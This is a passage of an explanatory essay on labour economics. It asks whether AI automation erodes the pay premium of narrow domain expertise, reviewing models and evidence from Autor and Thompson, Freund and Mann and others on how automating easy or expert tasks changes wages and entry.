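# Does AI automation of specialised tasks erode the advantage of narrow domain expertise?

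## What narrow expertise is and why it has paid

Narrow domain expertise is the ability, gained by long training or practice in one field, to do tasks that most workers cannot do. Tax lawyers and underwater welders both have it. Economists explain such specialists' pay by noting that concentrating on one field makes a worker better at it and that few others have made the same investment. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now draft contracts, write software and interpret medical images, which all used to require years of preparation. Whether this weakens the position of people who trained for this work depends on what employers and clients were paying them for.

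### Tasks, jobs and specialists

A task is one unit of work, and a job bundle is the set of tasks that one worker performs. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) use the example of a plumber, who fixes pipes but also diagnoses faults, estimates costs, orders supplies, schedules appointments and explains problems to customers. Diagnosing a fault takes expertise that scheduling an appointment doesn't. Most experts spend part of the day on work that almost anyone could do. Automation, in which a machine takes over a task that a worker used to do, can affect either the expert or the non-expert tasks in a bundle.

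A plumber who works only on gas boilers is a specialist because her skill lies in a few related tasks. Someone who mends taps, hangs doors and replaces sockets is a generalist. The two words describe how widely a worker's skill is spread, not how much skill they have. A family doctor is a generalist compared with a heart surgeon, but still has years of training.

### Productivity and scarcity

A worker who sticks to a narrow set of tasks gets better at them and has more reason to study them. Becker and Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, give the example of surgeons. Operating often keeps their skills sharp and makes surgical knowledge worth acquiring, which it hardly is for a doctor who operates only occasionally. In their model, all workers start out identical and later differ in skill only because they concentrated on different tasks. Any worker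 could have taken another's place, so nobody earns more than a colleague, and dividing the work makes all of them richer.

To earn more than other people, a specialist also needs scarce expertise. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2026) compare air traffic controllers with crossing guards. Both prevent collisions, but in the United States the median controller earns $137,380 a year and the median crossing guard $36,370. In Noema's *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, Autor attributes this gap to training, since a controller needs years of education and apprenticeship while most states require no formal training for crossing guards. The extra pay a worker earns because few others can do the work is called the expertise premium. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) write that expertise has market value only if it is scarce and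 goes into something people will pay for. A crossing guard's skill doesn't meet the first condition, and great skill in an obscure hobby doesn't meet the second.

Specialising narrowly is therefore not enough to earn high pay. Yang Yanqing and An Xu (2026), in *The Structural Reset of the Division of Labour*, an essay for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cite an observation by the mathematician Charles Babbage. An employer who hires an all-round craftsman has to pay the rate for his hardest skill even while he does easy work. If the employer splits the job, cheaper workers can do the easy steps. Those workers may be as specialised as a surgeon, but they are paid less because they are easy to replace.

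There is also a limit to how far it makes sense to specialise. Adam Smith thought the size of the market set this limit, since a small market cannot keep many specialists busy. Becker and Murphy think that in modern economies the cost of coordinating specialists usually limits specialisation first. They imagine a team of *n* workers who share equally all the tasks that a product requires. Net output per member is *B*(*H*, *n*) − *C*(*n*). *B* is what each member produces, which grows with general knowledge *H* and with the size of the team, because everyone handles fewer tasks. *C* is the coordination cost per member, which also grows with the team because messages get lost, people shirk, and someone whose piece is indispensable can hold out for more money. Specialising further is worthwhile until another split would add as much coordination cost as output.

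Most children's doctors do not specialise in one disease. They would learn more about it if they did, but parents often do not know what is wrong and would have to take the child to several doctors to find out. Specialists still exist for cancer and liver disease because these require such extensive knowledge. In Becker and Murphy's model, growing knowledge increases specialisation across the whole economy. They estimate that specialists made up probably no more than 15 percent of physicians in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75 percent of American physicians when they wrote.

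### What specialising has earned and what it costs

Occupations that demand more expertise pay more. Autor and Thompson scored the tasks of 303 American occupations by the vocabulary of their written descriptions, reasoning that a task described in rare, field-specific words probably requires specialised knowledge. They report that an occupation one standard deviation higher on this scale pays 16 to 31 percent more, even after they account for education and broad type of occupation. Because the comparison is between occupations, some of the gap may come from differences in the people who enter them.

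Newer job titles pay more than older ones, perhaps partly because the skills they require are scarce. Autor and colleagues took the job descriptions that American workers wrote on survey forms between 2011 and 2023 and matched them to the period in which the Census Bureau first listed each title. They then compared workers of similar background in the same occupation, industry and county. Titles that first appeared between 2000 and 2018 paid about 4.7 percent more than work that already existed in 1970. Titles from the 1980s and 1990s paid about 1.6 percent more, and those from the 1970s paid no premium. The premium may fade as more people learn the skill, or the recent titles may have paid better from the start than earlier ones did. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two explanations. If the first explanation is right, the premium for a scarce skill fades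 even without AI, so a decline in one specialism's premium is weak evidence that AI caused it.

The longest record comes from Skoglund, Molinder and Enflo (2026), whose *What the history of (new) jobs can tell us about the impact* follows Swedish occupations from 1880 to 2019 using complete census counts and administrative data. They call an occupation "Smithian" if it arose from a deeper division of labour, and "Schumpeterian", after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, if it arose directly from a new technology. Soumaya Keynes (2026), in a September column for the Financial Times, gives a British example of the Smithian kind. Britain had watchmakers in 1550, and within two centuries their work had split into dozens of separate trades, including watch engraving, gilding and spring making.

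According to Keynes, the researchers had AI score each Swedish occupation on a five-point scale twice, once as a product of specialisation and once as a product of technology. Wholesale merchants and radiologists scored high on specialisation, programmers and electricians on technology. Between 1990 and 2019, the strongly specialised occupations accounted for about 60 percent of all employment and the strongly technological ones for about a third, though the groups can overlap because an occupation may score high on both. Skoglund and colleagues find that most new work comes from specialisation, which carries a larger earnings premium than either technology or newness. They also find that more than 70 percent of employment today is in occupations whose core function already existed in the late nineteenth century.

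This is good evidence that a finer division of labour has gone with higher pay over a very long period, but weaker evidence about depth of knowledge, because the scores are based on where an occupation came from. A wholesale merchant can score as high as a radiologist without comparable training.

The costs of specialising come out when a job disappears. Bárány and Holzheu (2025), in *The Two Faces of Worker Specialization*, measure specialisation as the distance between a worker's skills and the skills that jobs in the economy call for:

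Spec = Σₒ nₒ Σₖ (xₖ − yₒₖ)²

Here *x*ₖ is the worker's level of skill *k*, *y*ₒₖ is the level that occupation *o* requires, and *n*ₒ is that occupation's share of employment. The three skills are cognitive, manual and interpersonal. Bárány and Holzheu compare a sprinter with a decathlete. The sprinter is excellent at one thing and has few other events to turn to. If every job in the economy were for sprinters, she would not count as specialised, because every job would suit her.

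Unemployed workers who are strong in some skills and weak in others should take longer to find a suitable job, because fewer exist, but that job should pay them more because it makes better use of their strengths. Bárány and Holzheu found both effects among about 2,700 American and 18,300 French workers whose employers had shut down. They studied closures because these put everyone out of work, however well their skills matched their jobs. Managers in education and managers in food services have the same average skill, but education managers are far more specialised (0.76 against 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1). An education manager is estimated to spend 19 to 21 more days without work than a food services manager, and then to earn 5 percent more in France, or 15 percent more in the United States, on taking a new job.

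Higher wages went mainly to workers with strong cognitive and interpersonal skills, while longer job searches hurt lower-skilled workers most. When Bárány and Holzheu fitted their model to the French data, specialisation slightly worsened an unemployed worker's prospects overall. When they reran the model with job offers spread evenly over all combinations of skills, specialisation became an advantage for workers with low and medium skills. The shortage of suitable jobs nearby therefore hurts these workers more than narrowness itself.

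Two things limit how far this result generalises. In a second sample, of workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs, specialisation had no statistically significant effect on time out of work. Bárány and Holzheu attribute this to employers choosing whom to lay off, which is plausible, but the finding then depends on the closures. The measure is also coarse. It infers workers' skills from their last occupation and reduces them to three numbers, so it captures imbalance between broad kinds of ability but would miss most of the differences between medical specialties.

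When an employer closes, the occupation survives. *Worker specialization and the consequences of occupational decline* (Ek, 2025) studies the harder case, in which demand for a whole kind of work shrinks. It counts workers as specialised if they would lose a lot by moving to their best alternative. As routine work declined, generalists were disproportionately likely to leave it, and their wages then grew about as fast as those of similar workers who had started elsewhere. Routine specialists mostly stayed and fell behind. This finding is the closest of these to what people fear from AI.

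### The argument that AI removes the advantage

Yang and An argue that Babbage's principle has begun to reverse. Someone with a view of the whole business can now get copywriting, data analysis or basic programming from an AI model at very low cost. As a result, specialists in a single routine step lose bargaining power, and generalists regain the premium that industry once took from them.

1. Narrow expertise earns a premium because buyers need it and few workers have it.
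2. AI does specialised tasks cheaply, or enables people without the training to do them.
3. The expertise behind those tasks therefore becomes less scarce.
4. So the return to depth in one field falls, and workers with breadth gain.

Some steps are weaker than others. The first leaves out productivity. A specialist who gets better results from AI than an outsider does may keep an advantage even when the outsider's results are passable. Between the second and the third, the argument moves from tasks to jobs, but a plumber whose software writes the estimates still has to fix the pipes. The fourth makes two claims, but depth could lose value without breadth gaining any, since a model that can write both code and contracts also competes with generalists. Autor and Thompson consider a future in which machines eliminate the economic value of human expertise altogether, and a broad education would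 not protect workers in that case.

Luis Garicano, who wrote a book on "messy jobs", reaches a similar conclusion by considering coordination costs. Keynes reports his argument that the long trend towards specialisation could reverse if AI makes complex specialisms so easy to use that doing the work in-house costs less than coordinating with outside experts. Keynes imagines an economics columnist who builds her own website instead of hiring a freelance engineer. This argument works with less capable AI, because her website need not be as good as the engineer's if the difference matters less to her than his fee and the trouble of dealing with him.

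### Four things that "erode" can mean

People who say AI erodes the expert's advantage may mean any of four changes. Experts' pay may fall closer to that of other workers. There may be fewer jobs for experts, whatever the remaining ones pay. Employers may value expertise less when hiring, for example by requiring two years in a field instead of ten, or by asking for broader experience. Or the field may become easier to enter, so that people without training take up work that used to require it.

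Autor and Thompson treat expertise as both the source of the wage premium and a barrier that keeps other workers out. If a technology lowers the barrier, more people can take the job, so employment grows while pay falls. If it raises the barrier, pay rises and employment shrinks. Over four decades of computerisation in America, employment grew and pay fell for inventory clerks, while the reverse happened for accounting clerks. Easier entry helps newcomers but hurts workers who already have the skill, a loss that job counts don't measure.

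Hiring is harder to observe. An employer can change what it asks of applicants long before it changes the pay of existing staff, so wages in an occupation can stay stable while expertise becomes less valuable to people trying to enter it. Measures of AI exposure, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, are also not enough to predict which of the four changes will follow. Two occupations can have the same exposure but differ in the work that remains for people, and according to Autor and Thompson, the remaining work determines who qualifies for the job and what it pays.

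## How pay and entry change when a job's easy or expert tasks are automated

In 1980, American bookkeeping clerks and inventory clerks did similar work. Bookkeepers recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements, while inventory clerks checked stock against records and worked out prices. Both followed rules that programmers could write into software, and over the next four decades computers took over much of their work. Autor and Thompson built their model to explain why the two jobs still fared so differently.

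### The hardest remaining task decides who gets in

The model puts every task on a single scale of difficulty and every worker on the same scale. Worker *i*, whose expertise is *e*ᵢ, can do task *t* only if

*e*ᵢ ≥ *t*

A worker at level 5 can do everything rated 5 or below and nothing above it.

In Autor and Thompson's model, a worker must do every task in a job that machines don't. They think this is realistic because some tasks are hard to hand over. Most professionals, for instance, file their own travel expenses, since only the traveller knows what each receipt was for. A worker who can't do one of the remaining tasks produces nothing, so only people who can do the hardest one can enter the job. Everyone who can do that task produces the same amount, regardless of any extra expertise. A very expert worker therefore gains nothing from her greater expertise in an undemanding job, so she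 picks the most demanding job she can do.

Automation has three effects on such a job. It displaces workers from the automated task, and it makes them more productive in the rest of the job because they have more time for it. Economists' earlier models included both effects. Autor and Thompson add a third effect. The expertise behind the automated task is no longer needed, so people who never had it can now do the job. If machines can do every task up to level *I*, the limit for a worker with expertise *e*ᵢ becomes max(*e*ᵢ, *I*). Everyone below *I* can hold jobs up to that level without training.

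Suppose a job consists of three tasks, rated 1, 3 and 8. Their average difficulty is 4 and the entry bar is 8.

If software takes over the task rated 3, the job still requires someone who can do the task rated 8, and the average difficulty of the remaining tasks rises to 4.5. A worker who used to spend a third of her day on each task can now spend half of it on each of the other two, so she gets more done. Her pay rises if customers buy enough of the extra output to keep its price from collapsing, as Autor and Thompson assume. Nobody new qualifies for the job, so she doesn't share the gain with newcomers. Employment in the job stays the same in the model, but it falls relative to jobs that have become easier to enter.

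If software takes over the task rated 8 instead, the skill needed to do the job drops to 3 and the average difficulty to 2. Everyone between 3 and 8 now qualifies, and employment rises as some of them move in from jobs that paid less. The newcomers earn more than they used to, but the people who were already there earn less, even though the software has made the job more productive. In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson gives the example of taxi drivers. Good drivers used to stand out for their detailed knowledge of local streets, but once satellite navigation supplied it, many more people drove taxis, and for lower pay.

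In the full version of the model, machines take over easier tasks before harder ones. A job's pay rises with each easier task they automate, then drops at once to the level of jobs that anybody can do when they automate its hardest task. Specialists in this model earn the largest premium just before their expertise becomes worthless, so a recent pay rise is no evidence that a field is safe from AI. Automation always raises total output in the model, but some workers always lose.

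Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, describe a "productivity–scarcity race". In their model, generative AI makes workers in an occupation more productive but also lets more people enter it. Pay can rise or fall, depending on which effect is stronger.

### Bookkeepers and inventory clerks

The two groups of clerks match the two cases in the example fairly well. Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic and left clerks with the discrepancies that someone had to understand. Inventory systems and handheld scanners took over tracking and price calculations, which had required training, and left mostly counting and shelving. Autor and Thompson give these figures, with pay adjusted for inflation:

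| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Their hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Their hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Inventory clerks started out earning $1.23 an hour more than bookkeepers and ended up earning $5.74 less.

The fall in the number of bookkeepers is harder to explain than the rise in their pay. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson attribute the fall to a higher barrier to entry. But in their model, removing an easy task doesn't raise that barrier, which stayed at 8 in the example. The barrier rises only if the job also gains a harder task, and the formal model doesn't include new tasks. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number may have fallen instead because software made each clerk faster and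 employers need only so much bookkeeping. Average pay might still have risen in that case, if the least skilled clerks were the first to go. The bookkeepers are therefore better evidence for the model's prediction about pay than for its prediction about entry.

Automation can also affect the same job in opposite ways over time. Inventory software removed much of the thinking from Amazon's warehouse jobs, which multiplied as the company grew. Amazon now plans to have robots do the work of more than half a million of these jobs. Autor and Thompson think warehouse jobs could become scarcer, more technical and better paid.

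### Testing the model on 303 occupations

Two occupations can differ for many reasons, so Autor and Thompson tested the idea on the 303 occupations whose task descriptions they had scored by vocabulary. The score depends on how rare each word is in a large sample of school and college texts and how closely it is tied to one subject. "Elasticity" and "pernicious" are both uncommon, but only "elasticity" suggests specialised knowledge, because it appears mostly in economics, while "pernicious" appears in law, medicine and journalism. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks.

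The method produces some odd scores. "Mop" is rated as an expert word because textbooks seldom mention mops, so Autor and Thompson correct for such cases with a list of 3,000 words that most nine-year-olds know. Even with this correction, dental assistants score higher than computer scientists, who earn about twice as much. Managers score too low because their task descriptions consist of vague phrases such as "improve efficiency". These errors matter less when measuring changes within each occupation over time, because a score that was misleading in 1977 is probably misleading in a similar way in 2018.

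To find out which tasks had disappeared, Autor and Thompson compared two government catalogues of American jobs, one from 1977 and one from 2018. Because the catalogues describe the same task in different words, they used an AI model to turn each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They counted a task as retained if the other catalogue had one close enough in meaning, and set the cut-off after checking 600 pairs by hand. By this method, file clerks lost the task of punching data onto cards and gained the task of entering data into computers. This could also be seen as the same task on a newer machine, so the method may overstate how much jobs changed.

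They then estimated

Δln *w* = α + β₁ΔXPT + β₂ΔTASK + γ + ε

Here *w* is an occupation's hourly pay, XPT is the average expertise of its tasks and TASK is the number of tasks. γ allows for differences between 12 broad groups of occupations, and ε is the unexplained remainder. A second equation uses employment instead of pay.

If an occupation's expertise score rose by one standard deviation, its pay would have risen by about 18 percent relative to other occupations (β₁ = 0.175 for pay). A rise of a tenth of a standard deviation went with about 5 percent fewer jobs (β₁ = −0.510 for employment). An occupation with 10 percent more tasks had about 3 percent higher pay and 14 percent more employment. Earlier models of automation do not predict this pattern of harder work going with fewer jobs while additional work goes with more.

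Pay tended to fall in jobs that lost expert tasks and rise in jobs that lost easy ones. It also tended to rise in jobs that gained expert tasks. The evidence on employment comes mostly from tasks that disappeared, because the estimates for new tasks are too imprecise to show much.

These relationships are statistically solid, but they explain only a small part of the changes in American jobs. The average expertise of American work rose by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation per decade. On its own, the change in an occupation's expertise explains about 3.5 percent of the variation in pay growth between occupations and about 2 percent of the variation in employment growth.

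A correlation also doesn't show which change caused the other. Employers who cannot find enough experts might, for example, simplify a job and hire cheaper people. Autor and Thompson therefore looked for changes that computers were likely to have caused. About two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared were routine, compared with 17 percent of new tasks. They calculated how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all the routine tasks it had in 1977. Pay rose in occupations where losing those tasks would have raised expertise and fell where it would have lowered expertise.

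In this second test, Autor and Thompson find almost no effect on employment until they drop four occupations in which employment had collapsed under automation and foreign competition, among them telephone operators and textile machine operators. They drop these because the model assumes every job keeps some tasks that machines can't do. That is fair for testing the model, but the dropped occupations are still relevant to a worker who wants to know what AI might do to her job, because they show what happens when machines take over the easy and the hard tasks together.

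The data also describe occupations rather than individual workers. When average pay falls in an occupation that has become easier to enter, its longstanding experts may be earning less, or newcomers with less skill may be lowering the average. Autor and Thompson find signs of both but cannot confidently separate them, so their pay estimate is not the loss a particular specialist should expect.

### Where the model fits narrow experts badly

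Of the model's assumptions, the single ranking of expertise fits narrow specialists least well. Anyone at level 8 can do every job rated 8 or lower, so a heart surgeon could practise tax law if it ranked below surgery. Autor and Thompson regard the single scale as a simplification, but it matters a good deal for specialists. If a machine took over a surgeon's hardest task, she would have fewer good jobs to fall back on than the model allows, so she might lose more. But her pay might also fall more slowly than the model implies, because engineers couldn't move into surgery in large numbers and newcomers would come mainly from neighbouring work such as nursing.

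The model also simplifies by taking each job's bundle of tasks as given, although employers may redesign jobs around what AI can do. It assumes that everyone who qualifies for a job is equally productive in it, so it does not cover colleagues who rely on different skills.

The model also leaves out learning. In real jobs, trainees do the easy work while they learn to do the hard work. If AI takes over the task rated 3, the bar for the job stays at 8, but beginners may no longer find anyone to pay them while they learn. Bouke Klein Teeselink, who studies automation and jobs, tells Singh in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work* that the supply of future experts then dries up and nobody has a clear solution yet. Autor and Thompson are more hopeful. They point out that medical residencies, legal clerkships and flight simulators already train people outside ordinary jobs,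 and they expect more such arrangements if experts remain valuable enough to justify the cost.

The largest doubt is whether results from the computer era apply to AI. Older software could only follow rules written by programmers. In most occupations, the routine tasks it could automate were among the easier ones, and the expertise required rose in 10 of 12 broad occupational groups. AI systems learn from examples, so they can take over work whose rules nobody has been able to state, including expert work such as diagnosis. The model would still apply, but more occupations might lose their expert tasks, as inventory clerks did. Expert work was also automated during the Industrial Revolution, when factories made hand weavers' skills worthless and left people with simple, gruelling work. Working-class living standards didn't begin to rise for about fifty years.

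### Autor and Thompson's two scenarios for AI

Autor and Thompson use the model to make near-term predictions for software and medicine. Senior engineers hand routine code and debugging to AI and spend more time on design, so their pay will probably rise. Writing working code was the expert task for junior engineers, so Autor and Thompson expect their starting pay to fall, though employment may grow as people enter who know what they want to build but lack deep technical skills. In medicine, AI that can diagnose complex conditions may lower doctors' pay. Nurse practitioners could then earn more by taking on diagnosis, if the law allows it, but Autor and Thompson expect medical guilds to resist.

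Autor and Thompson then set out two scenarios for AI that can match or exceed people at all cognitive tasks. In the first, new kinds of expertise appear that nobody can yet imagine. About 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. Narrow expertise would still earn a premium, but often for different people. Factory workers who lost their jobs to machines seldom became programmers, and Autor and Thompson doubt that radiologists will become AI researchers.

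One recommendation for workers whose expertise loses its value is wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. An American programme for workers displaced by foreign trade covered half the difference between their old and new wages for a limited period. Eligible workers returned to work about three months sooner than similar ineligible workers and earned about $18,000 more over four years, not counting the insurance payments.

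In the second scenario, machines pass every worker on the model's scale. They do any task better and more cheaply than people, so human labour is no longer scarce. Beachfront houses and social status would still be scarce, but most people would have nothing to sell. Autor and Thompson see risks to both incomes and democracy, and propose giving everyone a share of productive capital from birth.

They do not say how likely each scenario is. They are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will still work, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but are less sure about 2040 and 2050. They also warn that AI may make experts more productive only for a short time. In chess, for example, teams of people and computers played better for a while than either could alone, but computers soon improved so much that people no longer helped.

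### What job advertisements show so far

Early evidence on generative AI comes from job advertisements. The *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), from the accounting and consulting firm PwC, sorts jobs by whether AI takes over their easier or their harder tasks. It calls a job "professionalised" if AI raises the expertise required. A recruiter, for example, no longer has to screen CVs and spends more time negotiating contracts. Jobs are "democratised" if AI lowers the expertise required, as the report finds for software developers and loan officers. Of the jobs advertised, 22 percent were professionalised, 52 percent were democratised and the rest had little exposure to AI. If this is right, AI lowers the expertise a job requires more than twice as often as it raises it, whereas computers mostly raised it.

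The pay figures fit Autor and Thompson's model. Between 2021 and 2025, advertised pay rose by 37 percent in professionalised jobs and by 26 percent in democratised ones. The model also predicts faster job growth where entry becomes easier, but advertisements for democratised jobs grew by only 17 percent between 2018 and 2025, compared with 39 percent for professionalised jobs. Exceptions include childcare managers, a democratised job for which advertisements have more than doubled since 2019 while pay has risen by only 8 percent.

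None of this shows that AI caused the differences. The comparison of job numbers begins four years before ChatGPT came out, and the trends come from only six of the dataset's 27 countries. Advertisements measure vacancies, so an occupation that people often leave will produce many of them even if it isn't growing. The categories are based on estimates of what AI could do. PwC sorted 380 job categories this way, after excluding 40 occupations for which it had too little reliable data on expertise. Giving each occupation a single label also hides the split that Autor and Thompson expect between junior and senior programmers.

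PwC argues that spreadsheets took over the hard parts of bookkeeping and that the number of bookkeepers fell as a result, while Autor and Thompson say that computers took over the easy parts. Bookkeepers' pay rose by 39 percent, which is hard to reconcile with PwC's account. The disagreement shows a weakness in both methods, which rely on judgement to decide which of a job's tasks are the expert ones. A different judgement can reverse the prediction.

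PwC also has a commercial interest. It sells advice on AI and on reorganising workforces, and its recommendations to business leaders include investing in AI agents. Some of its results are weaker than they look. It finds that among the American entry-level jobs most exposed to AI, advertisements grew by 35 percent between 2019 and 2025 for jobs where employers had begun to ask for senior skills such as team building, and fell by 10 percent for the rest. But PwC counts a skill as new in an occupation if it appears in more than ten advertisements in 2025 and at most five in 2019. An occupation passes this test more easily if its advertisements are increasing, even if its employers want the same skills as before, so the method may produce part of the gap.

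Klein Teeselink and Carey, whose expertise scores PwC used, examined job advertisements in 39 countries and found that wages rose slightly after the launch of ChatGPT in jobs where AI could do the lower-skill tasks, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026). This gives some independent support on pay, though it covers only two and a half years.

The slow growth of democratised jobs has at least two possible explanations. Employers and licensing bodies may still demand the old qualifications, which would keep out people who could now do the work and partly protect existing specialists until the rules change. Or AI may be doing so much of the work that employers need fewer people, however many qualify. Specialists would then face both lower pay and fewer jobs, as the telephone operators did.

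## Concentrated and broad skills within the same job

Two lawyers at the same firm can earn the same salary with different skills. One is excellent at reviewing documents but awkward with clients, while the other is decent at both. Autor and Thompson's single scale of expertise doesn't capture this difference. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) instead give each worker a separate skill level for each task, so the same software can raise one lawyer's pay and cut the other's. Their revised version (Freund and Mann, 2026) changes the AI scenario and some of the results.

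### Pay when workers have several skills

As in Autor and Thompson's model, workers must do every task in a job that machines don't. But there is no entry bar, so a weak skill lowers a worker's output and pay without excluding her from the job. The wage equation is

*w*ᵢₒ = *μ*ₒ + Σₖ *A*ₒₖ *s*ᵢₖ + *ε*ᵢ

Here *w*ᵢₒ is the logarithm of the wage worker *i* would earn in occupation *o*. The first term, *μ*ₒ, is the same for everyone in the occupation and reflects what machines contribute and, in the 2026 version, the price of the occupation's output. *s*ᵢₖ is the logarithm of the worker's skill at task *k*, and *A*ₒₖ is the share of her working time she spends on it. *ε*ᵢ captures whether she has a good or bad year. If she becomes 10 percent better at a task that fills 40 percent of her day, her pay rises by about 4 percent.

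The middle term means someone can earn well by being good at most tasks or by working in an occupation that gives the most weight to what she does best.

When a machine takes over a task, its weight falls to zero and the other weights grow in proportion. Freund and Mann give the example of a job whose tasks take up 20, 40, 10 and 30 percent of the day. If a machine does the first, the others grow to 50, 12.5 and 37.5 percent. They call this shift job transformation. The worker's pay in that occupation then changes, on average, by

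Δ*w*ᵢₒ = Δ*μ*ₒ + *A*ₒₐ (Σₖ *A*′ₒₖ *s*ᵢₖ − *s*ᵢₐ)

where *a* is the task the machine took over and *A*′ₒₖ are the new weights. The bracket compares her skill at the remaining tasks with her skill at the lost one. It is positive if she was relatively bad at the lost task, and it matters more if that task took up much of her day. Δ*μ*ₒ combines the displacement and productivity effects that earlier models already included. It changes everyone's pay in the occupation by the same percentage, so it can't explain why colleagues fare differently. If every job consisted of one task, there would be no weights to shift, and everybody who stayed in an occupation would gain or lose equally.

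### A specialist and a generalist

Suppose a lawyer's job consists of two equally weighted tasks, document review and client work. Output is the geometric mean of the lawyer's skills at the two tasks (the square root of their product). A specialist has a skill of 4 at documents and 1 with clients, and a generalist has 2 at both. Each produces 2, since 4 × 1 and 2 × 2 both equal 4. Once software takes over one task, output depends only on skill at the other.

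| | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at document review | 4 | 2 |
| Skill with clients | 1 | 2 |
| Output before automation | 2 | 2 |
| Output if software reviews the documents | 1 | 2 |
| Output if software deals with the clients | 4 | 2 |

The table leaves out Δ*μ*ₒ. If the software makes the whole firm more productive, both lawyers may earn more than the table shows, but the specialist will still earn either half as much or twice as much as the generalist.

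If nobody knows which task AI will take over, the specialist faces a gamble. Halving and doubling her earnings cancel out in proportional terms, and in money she averages 2.5 against the generalist's 2. Concentrated skills therefore widen the range of outcomes, but they lower the average only if AI tends to take over the tasks at which specialists are strong.

The chance of that is better than even, because people choose their jobs. Suppose another firm offers work that is 80 percent documents and 20 percent clients. The specialist would produce about 3 there (4 to the power of 0.8), while the generalist would still produce 2, so the specialist has good reason to move. If software then takes over the client work, her output rises from 3 to 4, but if it takes over the documents, her output falls to 1. Software therefore tends to free people from work they are worse at when it does a small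 part of a job, and to replace the skill that brought them there when it does most of it.

The losses are smaller if software can do only part of a task. In the original job, if software could review half the documents, the other half would make up a third of the specialist's work, and her output would fall to about 1.6 instead of 1. The firm might also let each lawyer do only what she does best, but the model rules this out by keeping the tasks bundled in one job.

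### Estimating skills that nobody has measured

Applying the equation to real workers requires knowing how good they are at each task. Surveys don't record this, so Freund and Mann infer it from workers' pay and choice of job.

They first sorted about 19,000 task descriptions from O*NET, the American government's database of occupations, into 38 groups that require similar skills. They then used an AI model to estimate how workers in each of 93 groups of occupations divide their time among these tasks. These estimates could easily be wrong, so they tested the method by predicting the answers to a 2012 German survey in which workers had reported how they spent their time. The predictions were highly correlated with the workers' answers.

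The pay data come from a survey that followed about 6,000 Americans from 1979 to 2018. Freund and Mann infer workers' skills from their wages and career choices. They illustrate this with software engineers, who write code, and economists, who write both code and prose. If someone has done both jobs, her pay as an engineer shows how well she codes, and comparing it with her pay as an economist shows how well she writes. If she has only been an economist, she probably doesn't code well enough to have preferred engineering. Freund and Mann look for the averages, spreads and correlations of skills that make the observed wages and career choices most likely.

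The estimates suggest that people differ widely in how well they analyse systems or produce technical documents, but much less in how well they do physical labour or prepare meals. Industrial robots mostly took over work that people do about equally well, whereas AI is taking over work at which their skill varies. AI should therefore affect workers in the same job more unevenly than robots did.

The fitted model reproduces the size of occupations closely, with a correlation of 0.94 between model and data, but it reproduces their average pay much less closely, with a correlation of 0.49. When Freund and Mann replace the time shares from before 2000 with later ones, the return to social skills rises in the model, which matches the historical rise other economists have found.

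A more serious problem for comparing specialists with generalists is that workers in the model can change occupation freely. In the 2025 version, only 18 percent stay in the same occupation from one year to the next, compared with 63 percent in the survey. Real people often stay because retraining is expensive or they lack a licence, but the model treats their staying as a result of their skills. Freund and Mann acknowledge that this probably makes skills look more task-specific than they are, which would exaggerate how much a specialist can gain or lose.

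### Freund and Mann's projections for AI

All of Freund and Mann's results for AI are projections of what would happen to pay if AI took over certain tasks. They are not based on data about how AI has affected pay so far.

In the 2025 version, AI completely takes over one task, processing and analysing records, while the prices of what workers produce stay fixed. Average pay rises in the most exposed occupations, such as financial clerks, but the workers already in them lose on average. The clerks who were best at handling records leave for jobs that pay them less, while those who were good with customers or at coordination stay and earn more. The largest gains go to newcomers who had avoided these jobs because they were bad with records.

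The 2026 version is more realistic because prices adjust and AI takes over part of every task, in proportion to how much of it earlier researchers had rated as fully automatable. On average, workers in moderately exposed occupations gain and those in highly exposed occupations lose, for the same reason as the specialist in the 80–20 job. The gains in moderately exposed occupations disappear when Freund and Mann hold the task weights fixed, so the pattern depends on job transformation.

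Outcomes vary widely around these averages, with both the largest gains and the largest losses among people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Freund and Mann call the stayers who lose "trapped" because the other jobs that would suit them rely on much the same skills, so AI lowers what they could earn there too. In the 2025 version, by contrast, those who stayed generally did well and those who left did badly. The results probably changed because the newer version uses a broader scenario, and a worker can escape the loss of one task more easily than the partial loss of many related ones.

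Freund and Mann also project that AI will lower the return to analytical skill and raise the returns to social skill and to skilled manual work. The return to a skill is how much more people earn if they are one standard deviation better at it. Because high earners tend to have more analytical skill, low earners gain somewhat more from AI in their projection.

This result is about which skill a worker has, not how narrow it is. A lawyer who does little except negotiate is as specialised as one who reviews documents, but she is projected to do better. Freund and Mann report that the lawyers who stay and gain are typically strongest at communication and contract negotiation.

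The projection also depends heavily on what AI can do. The ratings behind it date from an early generation of language models and treat mainly information processing as automatable. More capable AI would lower average pay in more jobs. If AI could also handle clients well, document specialists would do better and negotiators worse. Freund and Mann consider their 2025 results most relevant to the first three to five years after a change, because workers in the model never learn anything new.

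There is some observed evidence for the general pattern, though it comes from industrial robots, not AI. In German research that Freund and Mann cite, workers who stayed at their firms after robots arrived tended to earn more and move into more productive tasks, while those who left tended to lose out. But those who stayed may have been better workers to begin with.

### When workers can learn

Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, let workers learn on the job. They use five broad skills (manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal), which they take from tests and questionnaires completed by people in the same American survey. Each skill changes from year to year according to

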